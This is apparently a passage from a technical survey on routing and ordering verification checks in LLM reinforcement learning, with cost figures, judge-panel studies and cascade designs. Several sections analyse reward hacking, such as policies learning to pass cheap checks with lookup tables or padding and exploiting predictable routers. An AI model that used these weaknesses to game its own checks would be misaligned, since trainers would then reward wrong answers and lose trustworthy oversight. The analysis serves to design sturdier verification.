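The rule assumes that the checks' results are independent. If we add a second set of tests that costs 3 and rejects 50% of wrong answers, including all those the first set rejects, its ratio is 6. The rule therefore places it between the first tests and the judge, at an average cost of 7.8. But after an answer has passed the first tests, the second set rejects only one in six of the remaining wrong answers, so its ratio rises to 18. Running the judge second and the second set last lowers the average cost to 7.54. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when results can depend on one another in any way, so no known method solves large cases quickly. However, one algorithm finds an order that is guaranteed to cost at most four times the minimum.

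### Picking the most informative question

A computerised adaptive exam starts with an estimate of the test-taker's ability, usually the average. It then picks the question that should reveal the most about someone of that ability, marks the response, updates the estimate and repeats until the estimate is precise enough.

The calculation comes from item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer as a curve. In the two-parameter version, a person of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

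P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. A question with a higher a better separates people just above b from people just below it.

A question is informative if a small change in ability makes a large difference to P compared with the random variation in a single response. The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P) and the variance of one response is P(1 − P). Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives

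information = a²P(1 − P)

When difficulty matches ability, P is 0.5. A question with a = 2 then carries 1 unit of information, and a question with a = 1 carries 0.25. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information), so reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes four questions with a = 2 or sixteen with a = 1.

This advantage is so large that the rule keeps choosing the same few questions. A question with a = 2 carries more information than a perfectly matched question with a = 1 for anyone whose ability is within 1.3 units of its difficulty. If abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on that difficulty, this covers 81% of test-takers. The shared starting guess narrows the choice further. Everyone gets the same first question, and the second depends only on whether the first response was right, so the first two questions of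 every exam come from a set of at most three. (Exam designers limit how often a question may appear for this reason.)

In verification, the answer being verified takes the place of the test-taker, and the checks take the place of the questions. A verification system usually needs a verdict rather than a precise score, so it is more like a pass-or-fail exam. Such exams often choose the questions that give the most information at the pass mark. Since the pass mark is the same for everyone, the questions are ranked in the same order for everyone.

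### Chernoff's general design

Chernoff (1992), in *Sequential Design of Experiments*, a reprint of his 1959 paper, starts from the observation that scientists begin with tentative experiments and use the results to construct more informative ones. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, summarise his method as finding the currently most likely hypothesis, then choosing the experiment that best separates it from every alternative. With only one kind of experiment and two hypotheses, the problem reduces to Wald's.

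Chernoff measures separation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one result changes the log-likelihood ratio. For the check that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the divergence is 0.79, the average step calculated earlier.

Each hypothesis can cover several states, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) sets out in its restatement of the method. "Wrong", for example, could cover both ordinary bugs and lookup tables. Suppose two checks cost the same, give independent results each time they run, and have these pass rates:

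| Check | Correct program | Ordinary bug | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Judge looking for shortcuts | 90% | 60% | 30% |

If "correct" is currently the most likely state, each run of the tests gives 0.79 units of information against an ordinary bug but none against a lookup table. The judge gives 0.23 units against a bug and 0.79 against a lookup table. Chernoff's method picks the mix of checks that gives the most information against whichever alternative is hardest to rule out. Here it runs the tests 42% of the time and the judge 58%, which gives 0.46 units per check against both alternatives. Using the judge alone would give only 0.23 against a bug. The method chooses checks at random to cover the alternatives efficiently, not to keep the choice secret.

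The method covers only the alternatives on the designer's list. If the designer leaves out lookup tables, the tests give more information than the judge, whichever alternative is currently most likely. The method therefore always runs the tests, which a lookup table passes as often as a correct program.

When experiments differ in cost, Chernoff's *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (1973) divides the information from each by its cost. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) considers a monitor that chooses which of several processes to observe. Without that division, Chernoff's test always observes all of them, so it decides quickly but at a high sensing cost.

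The exam rule applies the same logic to estimating a number instead of choosing between hypotheses. *Active Sampling of Multiple Sources for Sequential Estimation* (2022) replaces the divergence with Fisher information, of which a²P(1 − P) is an example. Like an adaptive exam, its method picks the experiment with the most Fisher information at the current best estimate.

Chernoff's method is optimal in the limit where each experiment costs very little compared with a wrong decision. If c is the cost of an experiment and I is the information per experiment under the best mix, the total expected cost approaches −c ln c ÷ I. Any procedure that does better in one state does far worse in another.

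However, Chernoff cautions that his method gives an estimate based on a few results as much weight as one based on many. In simulations that stopped at error rates of about 5%, it did worse than a rule that picks the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty most. A system that runs three or four checks per answer always has only a few results to work from. Chernoff also notes that most of the theory covers experiments that can be repeated with fresh results, unlike a diagnostic test, where a repeat mainly corrects for measurement error. The theory therefore fits tests on new random inputs but not repeats of the same tests.

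### Choosing judges for a panel

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, estimate how informative each judge is from data, with no assumption that judges err independently. They run every candidate judge once on a small labelled set. For each combination of verdicts, they use the average label as the panel's prediction. The panel's risk is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the labels, and a judge's value depends on who is already on the panel:

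gain from a judge = risk of the current panel − risk after adding the judge

The method repeatedly adds the judge with the largest gain, after a penalty for cost, until no gain exceeds a threshold, usually 0.005. It then does the same within categories of examples, such as adversarial questions. A judge that helps overall joins the panel for every example, and one that helps only within a category becomes a specialist for that category. The system must identify the category before it calls the specialist. If a judge adds nothing, the method drops it as redundant, however accurate it is alone.

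On LLMBar, a benchmark where judges pick the better of two responses, this plan reached 73.3% accuracy with an average of 3.5 judges, compared with 66.9% for a plain panel of all seven. Zhu and colleagues then added four exact copies of one judge to the pool. Their plan didn't change, but risk rose from 0.206 to 0.286 for a panel that weighted judges by overall reliability, because it counted the copied judge's vote five times.

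Calling every judge and learning how to combine the verdicts was usually more accurate than the routed plan. The best such method had a lower risk in nine of ten comparisons, though often only slightly. The gap was larger on 500 competition mathematics problems, where the full panel's risk was 0.054 and the plan's was 0.068, but the panel used five calls per answer and the plan used 1.7. The choice of specialists was also unstable. The LLMBar assignments that Zhu and colleagues list as representative appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data.

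The threshold could also exclude a judge that matters for reward hacking. Suppose 0.4% of the labelled answers are hacks that the current panel approves, and a new judge would catch them all but add nothing else. The gain is about 0.004, so the method leaves this judge out unless the hacks fall into a category the designer has declared. Leaving it out is reasonable for a fixed set of answers, where the hacks barely affect the average, but risky in training.

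### Choosing a reward model during training

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, route checks during policy training. Their checks are reward models, which are trained on preferences to score response quality. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses, and a reward model picks the better of two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The router picks one of the four available reward models for each pair, rather than running all four.

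The router first learns which reward models tend to be right on which kinds of pair, using about 50,000 pairs with human labels. During training, it keeps an estimate of each model's usefulness and of how uncertain that estimate is. For every new pair, it uses Thompson sampling: it draws a random value from each estimate's range and chooses the model with the highest draw. This gives models with uncertain estimates a chance of being picked. An earlier method often settled on a single reward model after a few batches.

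The routed policy scored 75.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% for the best single reward model and 74.2% for a majority vote of all four. It also came first on the other four benchmarks. Wu and Lu's router does not consider what each model costs to run, so the saving comes from calling one model instead of four.

The router's ability to choose well came mostly from the human-labelled pairs, and it transferred poorly to a different benchmark. On new pairs from one of its training datasets, the router without online updates chose a reward model that gave the right label 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On pairs from the different benchmark, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%. Online updates raised the router's accuracy there only to 88.2%. In this last test the router labelled stored pairs, so the responses did not change in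 reaction to its choices.

The online updates also use a questionable measure of success. The system has no human labels during training, so it treats a low DPO loss as evidence that the reward model was a good choice. That loss is low when the policy already leans towards the response that the reward model ranks higher. Suppose the policy has learned to pad its answers and one reward model scores padded answers higher. Choosing that model tends to give a low loss, so the router may pick it more often, which encourages more padding. Wu and Lu's benchmark gains suggest that this effect did not dominate in their runs, but a router that learns from agreement with the policy cannot directly detect an error that the policy and the reward model share.

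### Training a critic to find the fault

*RLAC*, short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a critic instead of a ranking to choose checks. The generator, which is the model being trained, writes an answer. The critic, a second language model, proposes a specific criterion that the answer probably fails, such as a factual claim that may be false or an input that may break a program. An external validator then tests that criterion. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

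An answer is fully correct only if it satisfies every criterion, which is the same as satisfying the one it is most likely to fail. If a critic could always identify that criterion, checking it alone would be as good as checking them all. Real critics make mistakes, so Wu and colleagues train the critic alongside the generator and let it propose several criteria per answer.

RLAC was first tested on writing short biographies. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate factual claims, and the critic picked four as likely errors. The validator checked that each of these claims appeared in the biography, so that the critic could not earn rewards by inventing false ones, and then compared it with Wikipedia. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, the share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and made 439,000 validator calls, 5.7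 times RLAC's 77,000. The ratio was 4.4 for four-sentence biographies, so the saving grew with length. These counts exclude the computing needed to run and train the critic. The critic was weak at first, and accuracy dipped slightly in the early rounds before improving.

For programming, the critic wrote test inputs, and the validator compared the program's output with that of a reference solution. RLAC averaged 56.6% across the benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for training on a fixed set of tests and 55.1% before training. It ran 97.5% fewer test cases than training on the fixed set (192,000 compared with 7.86 million), partly because it trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. Per problem, it ran nearly three-quarters fewer test cases (about 96 compared with about 360).

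The training depends on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts on biographies with random ones, a smaller generator was slightly less accurate after training than before.

### When the selector stops adapting

If the critic stops finding faults, every answer earns the full reward, and the generator stops learning because it has no failing answers to compare with the passing ones. You can't tell from the reward alone whether the answers have become good or the critic is missing their faults. For example, 80% of answers pass if half have a fault and the critic finds 40% of those faults, but also if a quarter have a fault and the critic finds 80% of them.

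Wu and colleagues tested the second danger by freezing the critic while the generator kept training. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. A shortage of bugs is unlikely to explain the drop, because the generator trained with the frozen critic scored lower on HumanEval, a programming benchmark (92.1% compared with 93.3%). In biographies, the generator trained with the frozen critic wrote fewer claims. A slightly higher share of them were correct (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but it gave only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 for the generator whose critic kept training and 19.6 for the untrained model.

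A frozen critic still reads each answer before choosing a test, whereas the cost-ordering rule uses the same order for every answer until someone measures the rejection rates again. Suppose the policy in the opening example learns to get 95% of its wrong answers past the tests, up from 60%. Running the tests first then costs 10.5 per wrong answer instead of 7, and the judge becomes the better first check. The designer loses only money as long as every answer must still pass the judge, but if the system accepts some answers after the tests alone, the policy also gains rewards for wrong answers.

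Selecting for maximum information leaves a similar opening for reward hacking. Both rules are efficient while the answers come from the population on which the designer measured the checks. They are also predictable to a policy in training, because they rely on the same highly ranked checks. A check near the bottom seldom runs if the system stops early. If the policy starts to produce wrong answers that only this check would catch, the system will collect few results that could move the check up the ranking.

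## How much does adaptive routing save over a fixed set of checks?

A training step with 512 prompts and 16 answers to each produces 8,192 answers. If a judging model reads 2,000 tokens per answer, it reads 16.4 million tokens per step. A router that escalates one answer in five to the judge cuts this to 3.3 million. The value of that 80% cut depends on the judge's share of the total cost of training, and on whether a simpler change, such as always running one well-chosen check, would have saved as much.

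### What checking costs in training

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the stages of a training step for a 14-billion-parameter model. Scoring took 5% of the step's time for mathematics with rule-based checks, 13% for programs run in a sandbox, and 7% for answers graded by a 7-billion-parameter judge. Writing the answers (the rollout) took 66% to 72%.

Other measurements put the rollout's share of training time even higher. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites figures from roughly 70% to over 90%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took 84% of the time for code and 91% for mathematics when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. At those higher limits, even checks that took no time would shorten training by less than 5%.

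Gao and colleagues' judge was half the size of the policy, but judging took only a tenth as long as writing the answers. A count of arithmetic operations would suggest a larger share for the judge. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) estimates the computation for each rollout token as proportional to N + R, where N is the number of parameters in the policy and R the number in the reward model. By that formula, a judge of this size adds half as much computation as the policy's own forward passes. Judging probably took less time than this suggests because a model writes one token at a time, with a full pass through its parameters for each, but can read a finished answer in a single pass. The whole step also waits for the longest answer, which in their runs was at least 25 times as long as the median.

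Checking takes a much larger share of the time when a judge grades each answer on many criteria. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) trains models with such rubrics, and grading took 60 of the roughly 115 seconds in each step. Checks run by agents can also be slow but still take a small share of the total time. In *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026), sub-agents search a code repository for evidence that a fix works, which adds 41 to 180 seconds to coding attempts that average 2,308 seconds.

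The table shows how much time a router could save if four answers in five skipped the check, assuming that checking time falls in proportion and doesn't overlap with other work.

| Check | Share of time spent checking | Time saved by skipping four in five |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, mathematics (Gao and colleagues) | 5% | 4% |
| Running programs (Gao and colleagues) | 13% | 10% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge (Gao and colleagues) | 7% | 6% |
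| Agent that searches the repository (Zeng and colleagues) | 2–7% | 1–6% |
| Rubric judge (*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*) | 52% | 42% |

Overlapping the stages further reduces the time routing saves. If the rubric judge grades each answer as soon as the policy finishes it, the step takes as long as the slower of writing and grading, plus 15 seconds for the update. Writing takes 40 seconds, so the step falls from 115 seconds to 75 without routing. Escalating one answer in five would then bring it down to 55 seconds, but so would escalating two in three, because grading lengthens the step only if it takes longer than writing. In the same paper, switching to a different grader for all answers cut grading from 60 seconds to 18 and only slightly lowered the trained model's score. With overlap, that fixed change would give the same 55-second step as routing.

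A router might also free some GPUs, even if it doesn't shorten the steps. Gao and colleagues note that systems often reserve a quarter of their GPUs for the judge. Checking also takes a larger share of the time as engineers speed up the other stages. After Gao and colleagues shortened the rollouts, scoring took nearly 22% of the time for code.

A router that tests only a few answers from each software repository runs fewer tests, but it still needs an environment with the right dependencies for every repository. Zeng and colleagues report that automated tools can build such an environment for only a limited share of repositories. They used their agent instead of tests to check every answer. The model trained this way fixed 62.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 62.4% for a model trained on test results.

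### Comparing routers with every fixed subset

Hu and colleagues' *RouteAudit* focuses on comparing adaptive routing with fixed subsets of checks. They used GSM8K and held out 1,319 problems for the final test. Each problem had two stored answers, one from a small model that was right on 45% or 65% of problems, depending on its size, and one from a 4-billion-parameter model that was right on 89.3%. The system had to return one of the two answers or abstain.

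It could pay for up to three checks:

- the small model's assessment of its own answer, at a declared cost of 2 units
- a comparison of the two answers, including a verdict from the larger model, at 4 units
- the larger model's assessment of its own answer, at 4 units

A small neural network combined the results of whichever checks had run and returned the answer it scored as more likely to be correct. Hu and colleagues used the same network for routers and fixed subsets of checks, so a router could not look better or worse just because it combined the results differently.

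Hu and colleagues ran the experiment in four settings, combining two sizes of small model with either the first two checks or all three. The fixed options were every non-empty subset of the available checks (three subsets for two checks, seven for three) and abstaining on every problem. When checks are expensive, a router may do best by never running any, which requires no judgement about individual problems. Their earlier analysis left out the option of always abstaining, so routing wrongly appeared able to improve on the fixed options at 12 of 28 price points.

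At the main price, the value of a policy was

value = accuracy − 0.1 × (checks run ÷ checks available)

With two checks and the larger of the small models, running both checks gave an accuracy of 89.84% and a value of 0.798. The comparison check alone gave the same accuracy and a value of 0.848. Hu and colleagues used separate calibration data to pick a single check for each of four settings. In three of them, that check matched the full set's accuracy with 50% or 67% fewer calls. In the fourth, they picked the larger model's self-assessment, which was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the full set. The comparison check would have matched the full set's accuracy there too.

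Hu and colleagues trained 480 routers, one for each combination of six router types, four sets of input features, five random seeds and the four settings. No router type beat the best fixed option at the main price. The best type, a contextual bandit, learned to run the same check on every problem. It tied with the best fixed option when two checks were available and did slightly worse when there were three.

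Older routers from the same project, which used a different rule for combining results, did worse. They lost 3.8 to 17.1 percentage points of accuracy compared with running both checks. The largest loss came mainly from answers the router accepted early because the small model had rated its own answer favourably.

In a smaller test, the same group found no benefit from adding a stage to a cascade. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeLedger*, compared two cascades on 128 stored problems. When the small model's answer was doubtful, one cascade went straight to the larger model, and the other ran a format check first. Both matched the stored answer 32% of the time, but the cascade with the format check cost more.

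### Why the extra checks added so little

The checks in *RouteAudit* made many of the same mistakes. For the larger of the two small models, the self-assessment was wrong on 36.9% of problems and the comparison check on 28.1%. Both were wrong on 26.0% of problems, compared with the 10.4% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.72. Across both small models, the self-assessment's correlation with the other two checks ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the correlation between the comparison check and the large model's self-assessment, although both use the same model.

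A low correlation doesn't always mean that a second check is useful. The lowest figure, 0.57, comes from the smaller of the small models, whose self-assessment was wrong on 55% of problems. For this model, when the comparison check was wrong, the self-assessment was right only 4% of the time. The correlation is only moderate because the self-assessment also made many errors when the comparison check was right. A designer deciding whether to add a check therefore needs to know how often it is right when the existing check is wrong.

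The checks also had little room to improve accuracy. Always returning the larger model's answer gave the correct answer to 1,178 of the 1,319 problems, and the best fixed subset added only five to seven more. The experiment used only language-model checks, all run on the same stored answers. A program's test results and a judge's reading of its code might fail in more varied ways, and Hu and colleagues warn that they tested no such combination.

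### How much room was left for a better router

To estimate the most that any router could gain, Hu and colleagues calculated how well an oracle would do by picking the best subset of checks for each problem. The headroom is the difference between the oracle and the best fixed subset. No real router could capture all of it, because the oracle uses the correct answers to pick.

Excluding abstentions, the estimated headroom at the main price was 0.011 to 0.017, equivalent to an accuracy gain of 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points at no extra cost. But the uncertainty is large. With abstaining allowed, the upper bounds ran from 0.034 to 0.045, well above the 0.01 that Hu and colleagues had chosen as the smallest gain worth having. They hadn't verified that these bounds hold as often as they should, so the true headroom could be higher than 0.045.

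The statistical test could also easily miss real gains. Hu and colleagues examined 17 prices in each of the four settings and found no router with a reliably positive gain in any of the 68 combinations. But in simulations, the test detected a true gain of 0.03 only 44% of the time and a true gain of 0.01 less than 3% of the time. Modest gains are hard to detect because the test corrects for hundreds of simultaneous comparisons on only 1,319 problems. The best tested router did appear to beat the fixed options at nine of the 64 combinations away from the main price, by up to 0.031, but choosing the best of many routers on the test problems inflates such figures.

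*RouteAudit* is therefore good evidence that these routers learned nothing useful for this set of checks, but much weaker evidence that no router could. Its most practical lesson is to calculate the headroom before training any routers. Hu and colleagues calculated it only after training 480 routers, and they concede that such a small headroom should have stopped them from doing so.

### Choosing when a judge should reason

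*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to routing. Its router, RACER, decides whether a judge should reason at length before choosing the better of two responses. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where the judge has to verify steps. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes it made the judge worse by leading it to consider irrelevant points.

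The router reads a numerical representation of the question and both responses, and it learns from examples where the judge has tried both modes. There are only two fixed options, always reasoning and never reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues compared the router with both. They also included a control that used reasoning at random, about as often as the router did. These are the results for a pair of 8-billion-parameter judges based on Llama:

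| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to never reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Reason at random | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| Router, tight budget | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| Router, looser budget | 80.9% | 2.89 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

With the looser budget, the router was slightly more accurate than always reasoning and used 30% fewer tokens. Its large lead over the random control shows that it picked the right cases to reason about, rather than just reasoning less often. Kiyani and colleagues' method also does better than random selection would on Sudoku. It solved 43% of puzzles, while running the strong check on a random 54% of puzzles would use as many strong calls and solve about 39%.

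The simplest alternative to a router is to ask the judge whether it needs to reason. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three sizes of Qwen3, and all three answered yes more than 99% of the time.

However, a designer can usually choose among more fixed options than these two. The Qwen3 judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached 78.4% accuracy when it always reasoned, using 19 times as many tokens as when it didn't. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 82.0% without reasoning. Each of its tokens takes a little over twice as much computation, so the larger judge also uses less computation overall unless its verdicts are far longer. Zhang and colleagues compared routers only within each model size, so their results don't show whether a router on a small judge beats a larger judge that never reasons.

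### Verifying again or thinking for longer

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, looked for better fixed options outside the set of checks. They gave a model with 4 billion parameters up to 4,096 tokens to solve each problem. Their router, SeVRA, then decided whether to keep the answer or have the same model test it and repair it if needed. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the results were:

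| Policy | Accuracy | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| Verify every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| Verify selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| Allow 8,192 tokens at the start, no verification | 76.0% | 5,124 |

The router skipped about half the verifications and reduced the tokens used after the first attempt by 27%. Total tokens fell by only 13%, because the first attempts used the same number either way. The router's 0.8-point advantage over verifying everything could be chance, but it reliably reduced how often the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, from 2.2% of problems to 1.0%. Allowing a longer first attempt instead was about as accurate as the router and used 28% fewer tokens.

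Many of the answers the router caught had been cut off by the token limit. On GSM8K, 2.9% of first attempts ran out of tokens, and the router selected 3.0% of all answers for verification. Verification raised accuracy on the cut-off attempts from 15.8% to 52.6%, but verifying every completed attempt lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A simple formula based on features such as the length of the attempt and whether it had finished came within 0.4 points of the best learned router on MATH500.

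Dip and colleagues conclude that developers should tune the length of the first attempt before adding a router. This advice only partly applies to training. Longer attempts may give a policy more correct answers to learn from, but the system still needs a check to decide which answers to reward.

### Stopping early or starting with a smaller budget

*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, does not compare its adaptive method with a smaller fixed budget in its main results. For each factual claim, a model makes up to 15 reasoning attempts, each ending in a verdict, and a second model scores them. The system returns the highest-scoring verdict. The adaptive version makes at least three attempts and usually stops once the best-scoring verdict leads the next by 0.15.

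On 2,495 numerical claims, adaptive routing reduced the average number of attempts from 15 to 9.2 and the running time by 42%. Macro-F1, a measure that gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones, fell from 51.5 to 49.4. Prakash describes this as comparable performance with much less computation, but always making nine or ten attempts would also have taken less computation than making 15.

A later experiment in the thesis, with up to 40 attempts per claim, makes it possible to compare fixed and adaptive rules at similar cost:

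| Rule | Average attempts per claim | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 15 attempts | 15.0 | 49.1 |
| Adaptive, at most 30 | 15.9 | 49.2 |
| Always 20 attempts | 20.0 | 50.1 |
| Adaptive, at most 40 | 20.3 | 49.4 |

At the same average number of attempts, adaptive stopping did no better than a fixed budget. This suggests that most of the reported saving came from making fewer attempts, and little from choosing where to make them. The table doesn't show that adaptive stopping is worse, because the differences are small and the two rules used separately generated attempts.

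Part of the problem is that the rule makes the most attempts on claims it may never resolve. When Prakash removed the limit for one difficult claim, the system made 1,827 attempts and the top two verdicts were still only 0.0003 apart. The rule also stopped too soon on some other claims. Among the 1,299 claims where it used five attempts or fewer in the main experiment, macro-F1 was 45.2, compared with 49.6 when the full budget was used on the same claims.

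Prakash also tried a router that predicted which attempts were worth scoring. It made 9% fewer calls to the scoring model than adaptive stopping did, but it needed more attempts to choose from, and total running time rose from 11.4 to 12.4 hours.

### Savings on answers that never adapt

Neither *RouteAudit* nor the other experiments trained the models that wrote the answers, so they can't show whether the savings would last through such training. Some of the older *RouteAudit* routers are labeled RLVR, but their training changed only the router.

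The savings could also grow because the router misses more wrong answers. Suppose the router in the opening example escalates one answer in five because the first check has low confidence in it. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that this check passes with high confidence, escalations might fall to one in ten. The judge would then read 1.6 million tokens per step instead of 3.3 million, and the router would appear more efficient while rewarding more wrong answers.

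A fixed subset of checks chosen using stored answers has a similar weakness. In *RouteAudit*, with the larger of the small models, the comparison check made about 370 errors, and the small model's self-assessment was right in only 27 of those cases. Dropping the self-assessment therefore did not hurt results on the stored answers. But a policy trained against the comparison check alone might produce many more errors like those 27, and the designer would already have removed the check that catches them.

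Zhang and colleagues prepare their router for change by training it for the worst case among all mixtures of examples within a set distance of the original data, which gives more weight to examples where the router does badly. They also test it on benchmarks that differ from the training data. But reweighting can only change the proportions of examples already in the dataset, so an exploit that has no example there has zero weight in every mixture.

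## Which wrong answers pass when cheap checks decide first?

When a cheap check decides some answers alone, the designer has to choose which of its verdicts are final. Early accept treats a pass as final and sends only failures to the strong check, while early reject treats a failure as final and sends only passes. The two arrangements can use the same checks and run the strong one about equally often, yet they let through very different numbers of wrong answers.

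### The same two checks in either direction

Suppose a cheap check passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a strong check passes 95% and 2%, and their errors are independent.

Under early accept, a wrong answer has two chances to pass, and a correct answer fails only if both checks reject it:

false accepts = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 21.6%  
false rejects = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

Under early reject, an answer has to pass both checks:

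false accepts = 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%  
false rejects = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

The last column of the table assumes that half the answers are correct.

| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Answers the strong check sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Strong check alone | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Early accept | 21.6% | 0.5% | 45% |
| Early reject | 0.4% | 14.5% | 55% |

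Early accept passes slightly more wrong answers than the cheap check does alone. The wrong answers that the cheap check accepts never reach the strong check, which passes a few more from those it does receive. Early reject passes fewer wrong answers than the strong check alone, but it rejects nearly three times as many correct ones.

If problems are so hard that only one answer in ten is correct, early accept escalates 73% of answers and early reject escalates 27%. About 66% of the answers that early accept passes are wrong, compared with 4% of those that early reject passes.

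These directions hold even if the checks share errors, as the checks in *RouteAudit* did. Early accept always passes at least as many wrong answers as the more lenient check would alone (20% here), and early reject passes at most as many as the stricter check would alone (2% here). Shared errors could therefore raise early reject's false accepts from 0.4% to at most 2%.

### When wrong answers learn to pass the cheap check

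Suppose the policy learns to write wrong answers that always pass the cheap check. The false-accept rate then rises from 21.6% to 100% under early accept, and from 0.4% to 2% under early reject if the strong check still rejects 98% of these answers. The lookup table in the meeting-room example is one such answer, with the visible tests as the cheap check.

Early accept sends 5% of answers to the strong check, down from 45%, because only the correct answers that the cheap check wrongly rejects still reach it. Early reject still works but uses more resources, because it sends 95% of answers to the strong check, up from 55%.

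Early reject can also discard correct answers, and this may happen mostly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier that works without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If such a verifier ran first and its rejections were final, about half the correct answers to the hardest problems would receive no reward.

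### Why mathematics pipelines accept first

Many systems that train models on mathematics use early accept anyway. Their first check is an answer matcher, which is reliable when it passes an answer, but the answers it rejects need a second check.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a matcher's rejections are mistaken in *TinyV*. They collected 226,000 answers that a common matcher had rejected and asked two language models to grade them again. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and disagreed with one. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, which the matcher's rules couldn't interpret.

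These rejections also remove questions from training, because the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts when none passes. Early in one training run, the matcher rejected all eight attempts on about half the questions, while the language models did so on only 35%.

Xu and colleagues therefore trained TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran it only on answers that the matcher rejected. This added 6% to the training cost. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a model trained with 512 GPUs, describes the same arrangement at a larger scale. In the model's mathematics training, a 7-billion-parameter judge rechecked every answer that the matcher Math-Verify marked wrong.

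The cascade from Huang and colleagues added 25.7% to training time and raised the trained policy's average score from 55.0% to 57.3%. The gain from a judge probably depends on the problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with the two kinds of verifier and found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to match. The choice of verifier mattered less for a dataset with many plain numerical answers.

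Early accept can also happen inside the matcher. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward function that accepts an answer immediately if the text matches the reference and otherwise runs Math-Verify's fuller comparison.

The policy also can't easily learn to write wrong answers that pass a matcher, because it never sees the reference answer. But it can read visible tests in the prompt, so the jump from 21.6% to 100% is a much more realistic danger for a cascade that accepts on visible tests than for one that accepts on a match.

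### A matcher that accepts wrong numbers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four matchers and found that matchers can still accept wrong answers. Xin changed reference answers in ways that either kept or altered their meaning, so the correct verdict was known in advance. One matcher tried three comparisons in turn: identical text, numbers within 0.01% of each other, and symbolic equivalence. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, because a difference of one is then within 0.01%, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller.

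The other three matchers rejected all these answers. The error occurs because a loose comparison can accept an answer without a second check, so it is a small case of the early-accept problem. But a policy would have trouble exploiting it, because its answer must already agree with the reference to about four digits.

Xin's results also suggest that designers could fix some false rejects without a judge. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejects by Math-Verify in its default configuration, often because a full stop or line break followed the answer. Cleaning up the text takes little computation and doesn't add a judge that the policy could exploit. But Xin generated these variants by rule, and real answers differ in other ways. In the answers that Xu and colleagues studied, formatting was the second most common cause of false rejects, after language.

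### The judge at the end of the cascade

When a judge rechecks everything the matcher rejects, most of the false accepts come from the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a judging model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If their errors were independent, combining them this way would lower false rejects to 1.7%. False accepts would rise from zero to 33.6%, the same rate as for the judge alone, because the matcher would send every wrong answer to the judge.

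The judge is also less reliable here than its average accuracy suggests, because the matcher has already accepted most of the correct answers and left a harder mix. Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and on average about a third of the answers it passed after the matcher had rejected them were wrong. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their four datasets, nearly half were wrong. Adding the judge there raised the share of correct answers accepted from 87.7% to 90.3%, but it also raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 1.2% to 4.6%.

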